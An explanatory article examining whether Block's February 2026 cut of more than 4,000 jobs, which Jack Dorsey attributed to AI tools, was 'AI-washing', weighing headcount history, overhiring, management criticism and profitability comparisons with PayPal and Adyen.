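# AI-washing accusations against Block's 2026 layoffs

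## What did Block announce, and what was it accused of?

Block, Inc. is an American financial technology company with two main businesses, Square and Cash App. Square supplies shops, restaurants and other sellers with card readers, payment processing and software. Cash App is a phone app that people in the United States use to send, store, spend, invest and borrow money. Block also owns Afterpay, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, as well as the music streaming service Tidal and several bitcoin projects. According to Block's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, the company began with Square in February 2009. By 2025 more than 4.5 million sellers used Square, and Cash App had 59 million monthly active accounts. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of both Block and Twitter, runs the company.

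On 26 February 2026, Dorsey announced that Block would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs, and gave AI tools as the reason. Within hours, critics replied that Block was cutting staff it should never have hired. The press soon called the alleged practice "AI-washing", which here means blaming AI for job cuts that managers made mainly for other reasons.

### The memo, the letter and the filing

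Dorsey explained the layoffs that day in a memo to staff, which he also posted on X, and in a letter to shareholders. Engineer's Codex reprinted the full memo in *Block Announces Layoffs of 4,000 People, Over 40% Cut*. Dorsey told employees that Block would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. More than 4,000 would either leave or enter consultation, the talks that some countries require before an employer can dismiss people. He wrote that the company was not in trouble, and that gross profit was growing and profitability was improving. But he said that "the intelligence tools we're creating and using", paired with "smaller and flatter ...", had made a new way of working possible, and that the change was accelerating. One such tool was Goose, an open-source AI agent that Block built, which uses language models to write code and carry out office tasks.

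Dorsey's explanation combines AI tools with a reorganisation, and a company can make its teams smaller and remove layers of management without new software. His memo gives no figure for the jobs that AI had already taken over. *Jack Dorsey's 4,000 job cuts at Block arouse suspicions of AI-washing* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted by The Star, notes that Dorsey put less emphasis on work AI had already replaced than on what he expected to happen.

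Dorsey wrote that he could either cut staff gradually over months or years, as the change he expected played out, or "be honest about where we are and act on it now". He chose a single large cut because he believed repeated rounds destroy morale and focus and erode the trust of customers and shareholders. He conceded that this carried risk. Block had reviewed which roles it needed, but "i accept that we may have gotten some of them wrong", he wrote (the whole memo is in lower case), adding that the company had built in flexibility to allow for mistakes. He did not describe this flexibility.

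The severance terms came near the top of the memo. Each departing employee would receive:

- 20 weeks' salary, plus one further week for every year of service, so that someone with five years at Block would get 25 weeks
- shares that vested through the end of May
- six months of health care
- their work devices and $5,000 towards the transition

Staff outside the United States would get similar support, with details depending on local law. In its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice that listed American companies file to report important events, Block estimated the one-time cost of the restructuring at $450 million to $500 million, or somewhat over $100,000 for each job cut. Block expected to complete most of the plan by the end of June.

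The same filing gives a different reason for the cuts, or at least a much vaguer one. Under the item on restructuring costs, Block described a plan to "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities", without mentioning AI. AI appears later, among the risks, where Block warned that the expected benefits of AI tools might not arrive. The wording is weak evidence against Block's AI explanation, because companies commonly use such neutral language in these notices and Block attached the shareholder letter containing that explanation to the same filing.

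Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* makes the case more boldly than the memo. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," Dorsey wrote, and a significantly smaller team using them "can do more and do it better". He thought most companies were late to realize this, and expected the majority to reach the same conclusion and make similar changes within a year. Few employers had been so direct. The previous October, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told analysts that his company's large layoffs were "not even really AI-driven", at least for the moment, according to The Star.

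### The results published the same day

The letter also reported good results for the last quarter of 2025. Block measures its size by gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of providing its services, before most staff salaries are deducted. Gross profit rose 24% from a year earlier to $2.87 billion, on revenue of $6.25 billion. The bitcoin business shows why Block prefers this measure to revenue. It brought in $1.98 billion, nearly a third of all revenue, but added only $118 million to gross profit after direct costs of $1.86 billion.

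Block's gross profit rose 17% in 2025 to $10.36 billion, and year-on-year growth increased from 9% in the first quarter to 24% in the fourth. Operating income, what remains of gross profit after staff, marketing and other running costs, was $485 million in the fourth quarter, up from $13 million a year earlier. Block's preferred "adjusted" version, which leaves out items such as restructuring charges, rose 46% to $588 million.

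Block also raised its forecast for 2026. It now expected gross profit to grow 18% to $12.2 billion and adjusted operating income to grow 54% to $3.2 billion. On Block's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call*, the finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told investors that the forecast reflected both the growth of the business and "a smaller cost structure". She said Block was acting "from a position of strength".

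These figures rule out the suspicion that Block was failing and using AI to hide it. They are weak evidence against the critics' actual charge, because gross profit leaves out most salaries and can grow quickly even at a company with thousands of employees it does not need. The unneeded employees would instead reduce operating income.

### Where the term "AI-washing" comes from

The term "AI-washing" originally described how companies marketed products, not how they explained layoffs. The research firm Gartner (2017) used it that July for software vendors that were "applying the AI label a little too indiscriminately", and compared the habit to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. The *AI washing* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki credits the AI Now Institute at New York University with first defining the term in 2019, but Gartner used it two years earlier.

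Regulators later applied the term "AI-washing" to false statements to investors. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which had advertised using AI in ways they did not. The two firms agreed to pay a combined $400,000. The SEC's head of enforcement also warned listed companies that misstatements about their adoption of AI could matter to investors.

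By the start of 2026, people were using the term "AI-washing" for job cuts. The Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer 'AI-Washing'?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, traces how the term's use shifted from companies that falsely claimed to use AI to companies that emphasise AI when explaining layoffs with more complicated causes. The research firm Forrester, in *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, defined the practice as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation" and said that many of these companies had no mature AI application ready to fill the roles.

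In the older sense of AI-washing, an accuser had to show that a company lacked the AI it claimed to have, which is fairly easy to check. The dispute about Block is over whether its AI tools are why 4,000 people lost their jobs, which is much harder to establish from outside. Nobody seriously disputes that Block had the tools and used them.

The term got its widest publicity when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told CNBC-TV18 at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that "people are blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do". *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in the same sentence he said there was also "some real displacement by AI" and that he did not know the exact proportions. He expected the displacement to become palpable in the next few years.

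Rogelberg's article first appeared on 19 February, a week before Block's announcement, so Altman cannot have been talking about Block. The technology writer Om Malik (2026) nevertheless used the remark against Dorsey two days after the cuts, arguing that when the head of OpenAI tells you your AI layoff story does not hold up, you have exaggerated. But the part of Altman's remark about real displacement would support Dorsey just as well.

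### Four claims inside one accusation

"AI-washing" packs several claims together, and the people who made the accusation against Block did not all make the same ones.

The most common accusation was that Block had too many staff for reasons unrelated to AI. Zachary Gunn, an analyst at the investment bank Financial Technology Partners, told Bloomberg that the cuts were "more about the business being bloated for so long than it is about AI". Jason Karsh, a former Block employee quoted by Futurism, called them "organizational bloat wearing an AI costume". The evidence is mostly Block's headcount, which more than tripled between 2019 and 2022. Showing that Block overhired also requires knowing how much its business grew over the same period.

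Some critics went further and blamed the surplus on bad management. Will Slaughter wrote on X, in a post reproduced by VentureBeat, that the cuts had more to do with Dorsey's "managerial incompetence" than with AI. Small (2026), in *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming 'AI Innovation.' Critics Blame 'AI-Washing.'*, also reports that analysts saw poor management as the real reason, but Gunn, whom Small quotes in support, describes bloat without blaming anyone for it. Overstaffing and bad management need separate proof. Malik lists Amazon, Meta and Google among the companies that trimmed their staff after the pandemic, and a reasonable forecast of demand can still turn out wrong.

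Dorsey conceded much of both charges. In a reply to Slaughter, he wrote that Block had over-hired during the pandemic because "i incorrectly built 2 separate company structures", one for Square and one for Cash App. He denied that this explained the 2026 cuts, saying that Block had corrected the mistake in mid-2024 and had meanwhile taken on more complicated work in lending and banking. It remains in dispute whether Block still had surplus staff in February 2026, and how many.

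Another claim is that AI could not do the work of the people Block dismissed. One sceptic in Futurism said that AI could not handle all the roles he had heard Block was eliminating, and that executives were treating it as equally useful in every discipline. This narrower claim could be true even if AI had taken over most of the work in software engineering, for example. Dan Dolev, an analyst at the bank Mizuho Americas, thought that the "vast majority" of the cuts were probably not due to AI, but his remark concerns Block's reasons for the cuts, not what AI can do.

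Finally, Dorsey was accused of choosing the AI explanation for its effect on investors. Aaron Zamost, a former Block executive, argued that the cuts were meant to show investors that the company was ready for AI. Weeks before Block's announcement, Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, described the AI explanation for layoffs in the Oman Observer as a "very investor-friendly message", and a more attractive one than admitting that the business is ailing. Block's shares jumped on the news, but investors' approval of the explanation doesn't establish why Dorsey gave it.

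### Why overhiring does not settle the matter

Block could have both overhired and replaced people with AI, though much of the argument in the days after the announcement was framed as a choice between the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 10,000 employees but needs only 8,000 to do its work the old way, and that new AI tools let 6,000 people do the same work. If the company then cuts 4,000 jobs, half of the cut undoes overhiring and the other half replaces people with AI. Proof that 2,000 of the jobs had always been unnecessary would not show why the company cut the other 2,000.

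The same gap weakens a comparison by the entrepreneur Marcelo Lima, whose post VentureBeat also quotes. Lima pointed out that Elon Musk dismissed 80% of Twitter's staff before the current AI tools existed, and that in his opinion the product improved. If he is right, a technology company can cut most of its staff without help from AI, so Block's survival with 6,000 employees would not by itself prove that AI was doing the work of those who were cut. But the example doesn't show that Block made its cuts without help from AI.

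The size of each share matters because of the word "mainly" in the definition of AI-washing. The Decoder found reason to think that Dorsey was "at least partially" AI-washing. Altman's phrase about layoffs that companies "would otherwise do" suggests a more exact question, which is whether Block would have cut this many jobs at this time if the tools had not existed. Overhiring in 2021 can explain why there were jobs to cut, but not why Dorsey waited until February 2026 to cut them.

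The explanation could be mistaken without being a pretext. Dorsey may have sincerely expected AI to take over the work and been wrong. He would then have made a bad decision for the reason he gave, which is a different fault from AI-washing. Even if the tools prove fully able to do the work, the explanation would still be a pretext if Dorsey had meant to make the same cuts without them.

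## Did Block hire too many people, and had it already corrected this?

Block more than tripled its headcount in the three years after 2019, and Dorsey admits that it hired too many people. It had been shrinking for two years before the cuts of 26 February 2026. Dorsey and his critics disagree about whether Block had already eliminated the surplus by then, and therefore about how much overhiring can explain the February cuts.

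### Block's headcount from 2019 to 2026

Block, then called Square, had 3,835 full-time employees at the end of 2019. Three years later it had 12,428, and the number peaked at 12,985 at the end of 2023. It had fallen to 10,205 by the end of 2025, according to Block's latest annual report, and the February cut was meant to leave just under 6,000. The year-end figures exclude temporary staff and consultants.

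The table below adds the years in between. The 2020 figure comes from Block's annual report for that year. The 2024 figure comes from the annual report included in Block's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2025). The 2021 figure is an estimate. Block told investors that headcount grew 46% in 2022, which implies about 8,500 employees at the start of that year.

| Date | Full-time employees | Change since the previous row |
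|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 3,835 | |
| End of 2020 | 5,477 | +1,642 (43%) |
| End of 2021 | about 8,500 | about +3,000 (55%) |
| End of 2022 | 12,428 | about +3,900 (46%) |
| End of 2023 | 12,985 | +557 (4%) |
| End of 2024 | 11,372 | −1,613 (12%) |
| End of 2025 | 10,205 | −1,167 (10%) |
| After the February 2026 cut | just under 6,000 | about −4,200 (41%) |

Block was already hiring quickly before the pandemic. Its headcount rose from 2,338 at the end of 2017 to 3,835 two years later, or about 28% a year. At that pace it would have reached roughly 8,050 by the end of 2022, some 4,400 fewer than Block actually employed. This trend is a fairer baseline than the 2019 headcount, since a growing company needs more people, but it becomes far too high if extended. By the end of 2024 it would have passed 13,000, when Block had 11,372 employees. Estimates of how far Block overhired therefore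 depend heavily on how many people one thinks it would have needed anyway.

The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, in *AI washing* (2026), attributes Block's workforce growth to both aggressive hiring and large acquisitions, especially that of Afterpay in 2022. Block's yearly totals do not separate employees who came with Afterpay from those Block recruited itself.

Afterpay was an Australian company, so the growth in Block's workforce outside the United States gives a rough idea of how many employees the purchase could have added. That workforce grew from 662 at the end of 2020 to 3,074 at the end of 2022, though it is unlikely that all of the roughly 2,400 additional employees came from Afterpay. Over the same two years, Block's American workforce nearly doubled, from about 4,800 to 9,350. Afterpay had American staff too, but they can hardly account for most of that increase.

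People who arrive through a merger can be surplus even though they were not overhired in the usual sense, because merged companies tend to have duplicate departments, such as finance and legal.

### Who made the case, and how strong it was

In a post on X that VentureBeat reproduced, Will Slaughter described the February cut as "unwinding less than half an insane COVID overhiring binge". He rounded Block's headcount to 3,900 in December 2019 and 12,500 in December 2022, which is close to the official figures. His description counts the entire increase as overhiring, but Block opened its own bank and bought Afterpay and a majority of Tidal during that period.

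Marcelo Lima wrote that Dorsey was not making the cuts because of AI and that Block had been "massively bloated for years". The analyst Zachary Gunn made a similar point. Their claim matters more than Slaughter's, because overhiring in 2021 can explain a cut in 2026 only if Block was still overstaffed by then. Neither remark includes evidence that it was.

Jason Karsh, who had worked at Block, also wrote "This isn't an AI story" in his post about bloat. Tangermann quotes the post in *Jack Dorsey Isn’t Telling the Real Story About Block’s AI Layoffs* to support the overhiring explanation. An insider's impression deserves some weight, but Karsh's post doesn't identify any overstaffed teams or give figures.

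Dan Dolev of Mizuho is often grouped with these critics, but his remark that most of the cuts were probably not due to AI doesn't specify what caused them. He and Gunn also accepted AI as a partial reason for the decision, while Lima and Karsh rejected it entirely.

None of these remarks includes an estimate of how many people Block needed in early 2026, so "bloated" could mean that it had 500 people too many or 4,000.

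### The staff cap and the earlier cuts

Block's managers had begun to move from expanding the workforce to shrinking it well before 2026. At the start of 2023 they still planned to increase headcount by 10% that year, to nearly 13,700, but Block ended the year with 12,985. In November 2023 it announced an "absolute cap" of 12,000 employees, which was in effect a decision to shrink because it already employed more than that.

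In its annual report for 2023, Block said it would get below the cap by managing performance, centralizing teams and functions to reduce duplication, and prioritizing its work. It did not list AI among these methods. Block expected to keep the cap until it believed the growth of the business had "meaningfully outpaced the growth of our company".

The cap is central to the argument in The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI*, which presents the February layoffs as cuts "already in the works" before Block turned to AI. The timing is less clear, because the annual report that explains the cap also lists AI among Square's four priorities, and Block already hoped to use it to raise productivity in sales, customer service and engineering. But The Decoder is right that Block did not justify the cap by pointing to AI, and wanted fewer people in 2023 for ordinary reasons.

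The February 2026 cut is much harder to present as a continuation of the cap. Block was 628 people below the limit at the end of 2024 and 1,795 below it a year later, so it didn't need to cut anyone in 2026 to stay under it. Block had arguably also met its own condition for lifting the cap, since gross profit grew 17% in 2025 while headcount fell 10%. The 2023 policy would then have allowed managers to start hiring again, but they cut two-fifths of the staff instead. In its annual report for 2025, Block replaced the cap with the restructuring plan when describing its workforce. Management's thinking had changed, but the cap doesn't show whether AI was the reason.

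Block got below the cap partly through layoffs in January 2024 and March 2025. Tangermann describes major rounds in both years. Headcount fell by 1,613 over 2024 and by 1,167 over 2025, but these net changes also reflect resignations and new hires, so neither figure is the size of that year's layoff round.

Block began another round of cuts shortly before the main layoffs. On 7 February 2026, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that Block was telling hundreds of employees during their annual performance reviews that it might eliminate their jobs. Up to 10% of the workforce was at risk, according to anonymous sources. The article links these cuts to an overhaul that began in 2024, when Block reorganized its reporting lines.

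A cut of 10% of Block's staff, about 1,000 people, is hard to reconcile with the figures Dorsey gave on 26 February. If those people had already left, Block would have had about 9,200 employees, but Dorsey wrote that it had over 10,000. The performance round may have been much smaller than the reported maximum. Or many of the people in it may still have been on the payroll, and Dorsey counted them among the 4,000 being cut. In that case, managers had already put some of those jobs at risk in performance reviews before Dorsey explained the cut with AI. The public figures aren't detailed enough to show which explanation is right.

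The earlier rounds also weaken Dorsey's argument that a single large cut would spare morale and trust. Employees had already been through layoffs in 2024 and 2025, and had heard about further layoffs less than three weeks before the large cut.

Block was already correcting its earlier overhiring before the 2026 layoffs, but gradually. Headcount fell by about 11% a year from its peak at the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate, Block would have taken until 2030 to get from 10,205 people to 6,000. The gradual correction therefore doesn't account for a cut of 41% in one go.

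A critic could answer that the correction was slow because managers were timid. They may have known for years that Block had thousands more employees than it needed, but lacked a good occasion to say so until they could cite AI. That would be a clear case of AI-washing, but it would produce the same sequence of headcounts as a sincere decision to replace people with AI.

### Dorsey's reply

Dorsey answered Slaughter on X within hours of the announcement, in a reply VentureBeat later added to its article. He admitted the overhiring and said Block had corrected it in mid-2024, but he also defended the company's size. He wrote that Slaughter's account "misses all the complexity we took on through lending, banking, and BNPL" (buy now, pay later, which is Afterpay's business). He called Block an efficient company, "better than most", and said it was now aiming for more than $2 million of gross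 profit per person, four times its pre-pandemic level, which had stayed flat at about $500,000 from 2019 until 2024.

The chief executive's admission establishes that Block overhired, since he had little reason to invent a mistake of his own, especially on the day he dismissed 4,000 people. But his claim that the problem was over by mid-2024 needs support from other sources, because it helps him defend his explanation of the cuts.

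It is also unclear what Dorsey thought Block had corrected. Taken literally, he was talking about the separate company structures for Square and Cash App. Merging them removes the need for two design departments, for example, but the extra designers remain until the company dismisses or reassigns them. At the end of 2024, about half a year after the correction, Block still employed 11,372 people, only 8% fewer than at the end of 2022. Either the double structure had never created many unnecessary jobs, or the reorganization left most of them in place. If it left them in place, Block could have fixed its structure, as Dorsey said, and still had too many people, as Slaughter said.

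In February 2026, Mascarenhas and Mason described Block as still trying to integrate Cash App with Square, which suggests the work was unfinished. I would not put much weight on this, because they may have meant the products rather than the departments behind them.

Dorsey cited the added complexity of lending, banking and instalment payments in Block's defence. He argued that Block had taken on work that Square did not have in 2019 and needed people to do it. The Decoder, however, lists these businesses among the things that, by his account, "added to the bloat".

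The record partly supports Dorsey. Block opened a bank in March 2021, supervised by federal and state regulators, and added Afterpay in 2022. In the last quarter of 2025, Cash App's short-term loan volume was more than three times that of a year earlier, according to VentureBeat. Banks and lenders need staff for compliance, fraud and collections, so Square's 2019 headcount is a poor guide to how many people Block needed in 2025. But Dorsey did not say how many employees the new businesses required, and software can handle much of the growth in small loans.

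His figures for gross profit per person are part of the same defence, since a flat ratio would mean that staff numbers had grown no faster than gross profit.

### How much of the last cut can overhiring explain?

Block added 8,593 people between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022. The February cut removed about 4,200 jobs, or 49% of that increase, so Slaughter was right that it undid less than half. But Block had already been shrinking before February, and it has cut about 6,400 jobs in total since the end of 2022, three quarters of the increase. That would still leave it with about 2,200 more employees than at the end of 2019.

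These percentages measure how much of its growth Block reversed. They would measure overhiring only if the remaining 6,000 people could have run the company without new AI tools, which is disputed.

Headcount fell by 2,780 between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 while the business kept growing, so Block probably had at least that many more employees than it needed at its peak. However, AI tools may have made some of the later departures easier. The highest plausible figure is about 7,000, which assumes that everyone who has left since the peak, including in the February 2026 layoffs, was unnecessary with or without AI.

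Block's February cut took it from 10,205 people to about 6,000. Critics who attribute most of that cut to overhiring would have to show that Block could have done its existing work, without the new tools, with fewer than about 8,100 people, the midpoint of those two figures. Block already employed roughly 8,500 at the end of 2021, before it owned Afterpay.

Block could quite possibly have managed with so few people. Dorsey himself says it was overhiring during the pandemic, so its 2021 headcount was probably too high as well. Lima's example of Twitter also supports this. But the critics have not shown it, and the tripling of Block's headcount by 2022 is not enough evidence.

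If Block had needed only 7,000 people, about 3,200 of the February cuts would have removed surplus jobs, many of which had probably existed for years. Dorsey might have cut them in 2026 because better AI tools convinced him that a much smaller company could work. He might equally have acted because of the share price, which had fallen 40% since early 2025 according to Small, and chosen AI as the more attractive explanation. Block's headcount would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about how Block was run, what its managers expected from AI and what they wanted investors to believe.

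## Was Block badly run before the cuts?

Some critics argue that years of poor management under Dorsey left Block with avoidable costs, and that he passed off the deep cuts of February 2026 as an AI transformation when he was really removing those costs. Block did keep much less of its gross profit than comparable payments companies, and Dorsey has admitted one serious mistake. Amrita Ahuja, the finance chief, responds by pointing to gross profit per employee, on which Block does better than its rivals. Neither measure can show whether AI was the reason for the cuts.

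### Duplicated teams and a distracted chief executive

Until July 2024, Block grouped its staff by business: Square, Cash App, Tidal, a developer platform called TBD, the bitcoin-mining business Proto, and a central "foundational" team. Each had its own engineers, designers and salespeople. That month Dorsey told employees that he would "reorganize our entire company by function", according to *Jack Dorsey is about to overhaul Block in a reorg* (Hays, 2024). All engineers would belong to one engineering organisation and all designers to one design organisation, whichever product they worked on.

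Dorsey said the change would fix problems of "collaboration, craft and flexibility". He did not list cost among them, and a person familiar with the plan told Hays that Dorsey had not mentioned further layoffs. Within a few months, however, Block eliminated every product management and product marketing job at Tidal. *Jack Dorsey's Block plans more layoffs just days after cuts at Tidal* (Hays, 2024) cites two employees who said the company planned more cuts at TBD and elsewhere before the end of the year.

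Malik, in *Block & Tackle*, treats Dorsey's admission that he had built two company structures as refuting the AI explanation for the layoffs. He calls it "the CEO confessing to a structural mistake while calling the fix an AI transformation". The dates don't quite support this, because Dorsey fixed the structure in July 2024 and gave reasons unrelated to AI. Malik's charge holds only if the February 2026 cut was a delayed completion of the same fix, which is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it.

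Critics also point to Dorsey's divided attention. He was chief executive of both Twitter and Block until November 2021, which covers the first two years of the hiring boom. But Block's headcount grew most in 2022, after he had left Twitter. Hays describes a longer absence, saying he became noticeably hands-on at Block only in late 2023, when Alyssa Henry left and he took over from her as head of Square. Block announced its headcount cap that same autumn, so hiring came under control at about the time Dorsey became more involved. One anonymous employee called him "the absentee dad that just came back" and described the result as "pure chaos", but this single complaint is weaker evidence than the timing of the cap.

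Malik also quotes Dorsey telling an all-hands meeting in February 2026, the month of the layoffs, that "a sizable portion of our population have been phoning it in". Malik argues that if so many employees were unproductive, the chief executive who built the workforce is to blame. The remark also shows that Dorsey was unhappy with his employees' effort shortly before he dismissed 4,000 of them, which he didn't mention in the letter explaining the cut to shareholders.

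### Tidal, Afterpay and the staff event

Block bought a majority of Tidal in 2021 for about $300 million. Malik calls Tidal an "also-ran music-streamer" that Block bought for no obvious reason, and Block's accounts have since partly supported this criticism. Block recorded impairments, which are write-downs of acquired assets that have lost value, of $132 million in 2023 and $134 million in 2024, and it attributes at least some of the 2024 charge to Tidal. The purchase looks like a poor decision, but a small one, since the price was about 3% of the $10.36 billion in gross profit that Block earned in 2025.

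Afterpay was a far larger purchase, which Malik puts at $29 billion, and he writes that Block is now "quietly unwinding" it. Block's results for 2025 don't show this. Block names instalment payments among the sources of Cash App's growth in the fourth quarter, and its losses on unpaid instalments rose 15% over the year because the business grew. These results don't settle whether Afterpay was worth its price. In its list of risks for the third quarter of 2025, Block said it had already experienced "certain of these risks" with past acquisitions, but the admission means little because the list is so long, running from integration problems to lawsuits.

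The staff event attracted more anger than either purchase. In September 2025 Block brought 8,000 employees to Oakland for three days, with performances by Jay-Z, T-Pain and others, according to BeInCrypto. Malik says it cost $68.1 million, about the annual payroll of 200 employees.

That figure is inferred from general and administrative costs, which rose by $68.1 million, from $475.8 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $543.9 million a year later. Crowther's *Block spent ~$68 million on an event for employees last quarter* shows that Block said only that the event drove the rise "in part", and that these costs were "roughly flat" without it. The event therefore probably cost close to $68 million, or about $8,500 per attendee, but Block has not published the exact amount.

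The sum equals 17% of Block's operating income for that quarter. The analyst Zachary Gunn, who later called Block bloated, wrote that some investors found it "hard to take a company seriously" on its profit targets when it spent so much on an event. The event is evidence of lax spending, but it doesn't explain the layoffs. The 4,000 jobs that Block cut five months later cost about $1.4 billion a year, based on Malik's own payroll estimate of about $340,000 per employee, which is some twenty times the cost of the event.

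The Oakland event may even help Dorsey's case slightly. Managers already planning to dismiss two-fifths of their staff would have had little reason to fly most of them there first. If Dorsey had not yet decided on the cut in September 2025, something besides the earlier overhiring changed his mind in the following months.

### How Block compares with PayPal and Adyen

Malik's main evidence for poor management is a comparison with two other payments companies, PayPal and the Dutch firm Adyen. He calculates that in 2025 Block kept 16 cents of each dollar of gross profit as operating income, while PayPal kept 41 cents and Adyen 53 cents. Operating income per employee was $167,000 at Block, $269,000 at PayPal and $281,000 at Adyen. He concludes that Block is the least efficient of the three "by a wide margin", and blames "a lack of operational discipline".

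He calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations, and they use a different kind of profit for each company:

- **Block:** Malik uses ordinary operating income, $1.71 billion.
- **PayPal:** his figure per employee, multiplied by PayPal's 23,800 staff, comes to $6.4 billion. That is the adjusted figure, without restructuring and similar charges.
- **Adyen:** his 53 cents matches Adyen's EBITDA, its profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. This is the measure that Adyen's *H2 2025 Shareholder letter* highlights, with a margin of 55% for the second half of the year.

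Malik also converts Adyen's figures at about $1.08 per euro, which is too low. He gives its net revenue of €2.36 billion as $2.55 billion, while EMARKETER's *Adyen shouts out AI integrations and tech stack as key 2025 accomplishments* gives it as $2.74 billion.

Ordinary operating income can replace all three. Stock Analysis' *Adyen N.V. (FRA:1N8)* lists Adyen's as €1.121 billion in 2025, and Digital Look puts its staff at 4,771. That is 47 cents per dollar of net revenue, Adyen's nearest equivalent to gross profit, and about $272,000 per employee. Malik used too large a profit and too low an exchange rate, but the two errors nearly cancel out in the per-employee figure.

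For PayPal, the fourth quarter gives a good approximation. PayPal's *4Q & FY 2025 Results* list operating income of $1.511 billion for the quarter. PayPal reported a transaction margin, its version of gross profit, of $4.0 billion for the same period. It therefore kept 38 cents of each dollar of transaction margin as operating income, and four such quarters would produce about $254,000 in operating income per employee.

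| 2025 | Block | PayPal | Adyen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income per dollar of gross profit, Malik's figures | 16 cents | 41 cents | 53 cents |
| The same, using ordinary operating income for all | 16 cents | 38 cents | 47 cents |
| Operating income per employee, Malik's figures | $167,000 | $269,000 | $281,000 |
| The same, using ordinary operating income for all | $167,000 | about $254,000 | about $272,000 |
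| Gross profit per employee | $1,015,000 | about $660,000 | about $570,000 |

Malik's ranking stays the same after the corrections, and the gaps shrink only a little. Block's and PayPal's gross profits still aren't directly comparable, because PayPal deducts losses on loans and fraud before calculating gross profit, while Block deducts them afterward. Block lends a lot of money, and these losses came to $1.34 billion in 2025. If Block had deducted them first, it would have kept 19 cents per dollar of gross profit instead of 16, which is still only half of PayPal's share.

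So Malik is right that Block was much less profitable than its peers. He describes the difference as money "leaking" between gross profit and operating income, and the accounts show where it went. Of each dollar of gross profit in 2025, Block spent:

- 28 cents on product development, which includes most of its engineers
- 22 cents on sales and marketing
- 19 cents on general and administrative costs
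- 13 cents on loan, fraud and similar losses
- about 1 cent on writing down the customer lists and other assets of companies it had bought

Some of this came from growth. Loan losses rose 154% in 2025, largely because Block lent far more, and most of the increase in marketing costs came from advertising that Block chose to buy. Block's operating income also rose quickly before the layoffs, from a loss of $279 million in 2023 to a profit of $892 million in 2024 and $1.71 billion in 2025.

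The comparison is also weaker evidence of overstaffing than Malik suggests. The last row of the table shows that Block earned far more gross profit per employee than either rival, so it did not have unusually many people for the size of its business. Its running costs per person were unusually high, at about $717,000 excluding loan and fraud losses, compared with roughly $420,000 at PayPal and $300,000 at Adyen. These costs include salaries and shares (Block gave its staff $1.2 billion in shares in 2025, about $118,000 each), but also advertising, software and office costs, which do not disappear when people leave.

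Block forecast adjusted operating income of 26 cents per dollar of gross profit for 2026, the year it cut two-fifths of its staff. PayPal's figure for the year before, on the same adjusted basis, was 41 cents. The comparison is a little harsh because Block expected the full savings from the cuts only in the second half of 2026. Even so, surplus staff can't have been the whole reason for its low profits.

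### Ahuja's reply

Ahuja answered the critics in an interview with Fortune, saying "I don't think this is about bloat" (Estrada, 2026, *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*). She pointed to Block's gross profit per employee, which was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed roughly the same while the workforce grew to around 13,000. It then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. In her view, the cuts were about giving teams powerful tools.

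Dorsey defended Block in similar terms, telling Wired that the company was level with or ahead of its peers. If he meant gross profit per employee, he is right. In 2025 Block earned about 50% more per employee than PayPal and nearly 80% more than Adyen. PayPal deducts loan and fraud losses before calculating its figure. If Block's are deducted too, it earned $884,000 per employee, still about a third more than PayPal.

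Dorsey and Malik can therefore both be right about the same year. Gross profit per employee measures how much business a company does for each person it employs, but does not include what those people cost. Operating income per dollar of gross profit reflects everything the company spends, but does not separate salaries from advertising or bad loans. A company with a small, expensive staff and a large advertising budget will look lean on the first measure and wasteful on the second.

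Ahuja's figures for 2024 and 2025 agree, allowing for rounding, with the accounts, in which gross profit divided by year-end headcount was $782,000 in 2024 and $1,015,000 in 2025. Dorsey was less careful. Fortune (2026) reports that he gave $500,000 for the whole period "from 2019 to 2024", which can be correct only if 2024 is excluded.

Block's gross profit per employee was flat in the years before 2024, which counters one of Malik's points, that staff grew much faster than the business did. Headcount rose 3.2-fold in three years (Malik says it "nearly quadrupled"), so gross profit must have more than tripled too.

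But steady gross profit per employee is a poor result for a company that sells software and payments. Once Square has written the code for its card readers, serving another thousand shops takes little extra work, so the ratio should rise as the company grows. US consumer prices also rose by roughly a fifth between 2019 and 2023, so $500,000 was worth noticeably less by the end of that period. A flat ratio at a company that tripled in size would be expected from large-scale overhiring.

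Dorsey himself took this view in late 2023. In a note that Hays quotes, he justified a cap on headcount by telling staff that the growth of the company "has far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue". By 2026, he and Ahuja were using the same years as evidence that staff and business had grown in step.

### Where the doubling in 2026 would come from

Most of the doubling in output per employee implied by Block's $2 million target follows from the layoffs alone, because the same total is divided among fewer people.

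Gross profit per employee is gross profit divided by headcount. In 2025 it was $10.36 billion divided by 10,205 people, or $1.015 million. The target for 2026 is $12.20 billion divided by about 6,000 people, or $2.03 million. Two changes produce the doubling:

- Headcount falls from 10,205 to about 6,000, which multiplies the ratio by 10,205 ÷ 6,000 = 1.70.
- Gross profit grows by 18%, which multiplies it by 1.18.

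The cut contributes a factor of 1.70 and growth a factor of 1.18, which multiply to 2.0, the planned doubling. Logarithms are the fair way to divide the credit because they turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 1.70 is 0.53 and that of 1.18 is about 0.16, which add up to 0.69, the logarithm of 2. The cut therefore accounts for about three quarters of the doubling, and growth for the remaining quarter.

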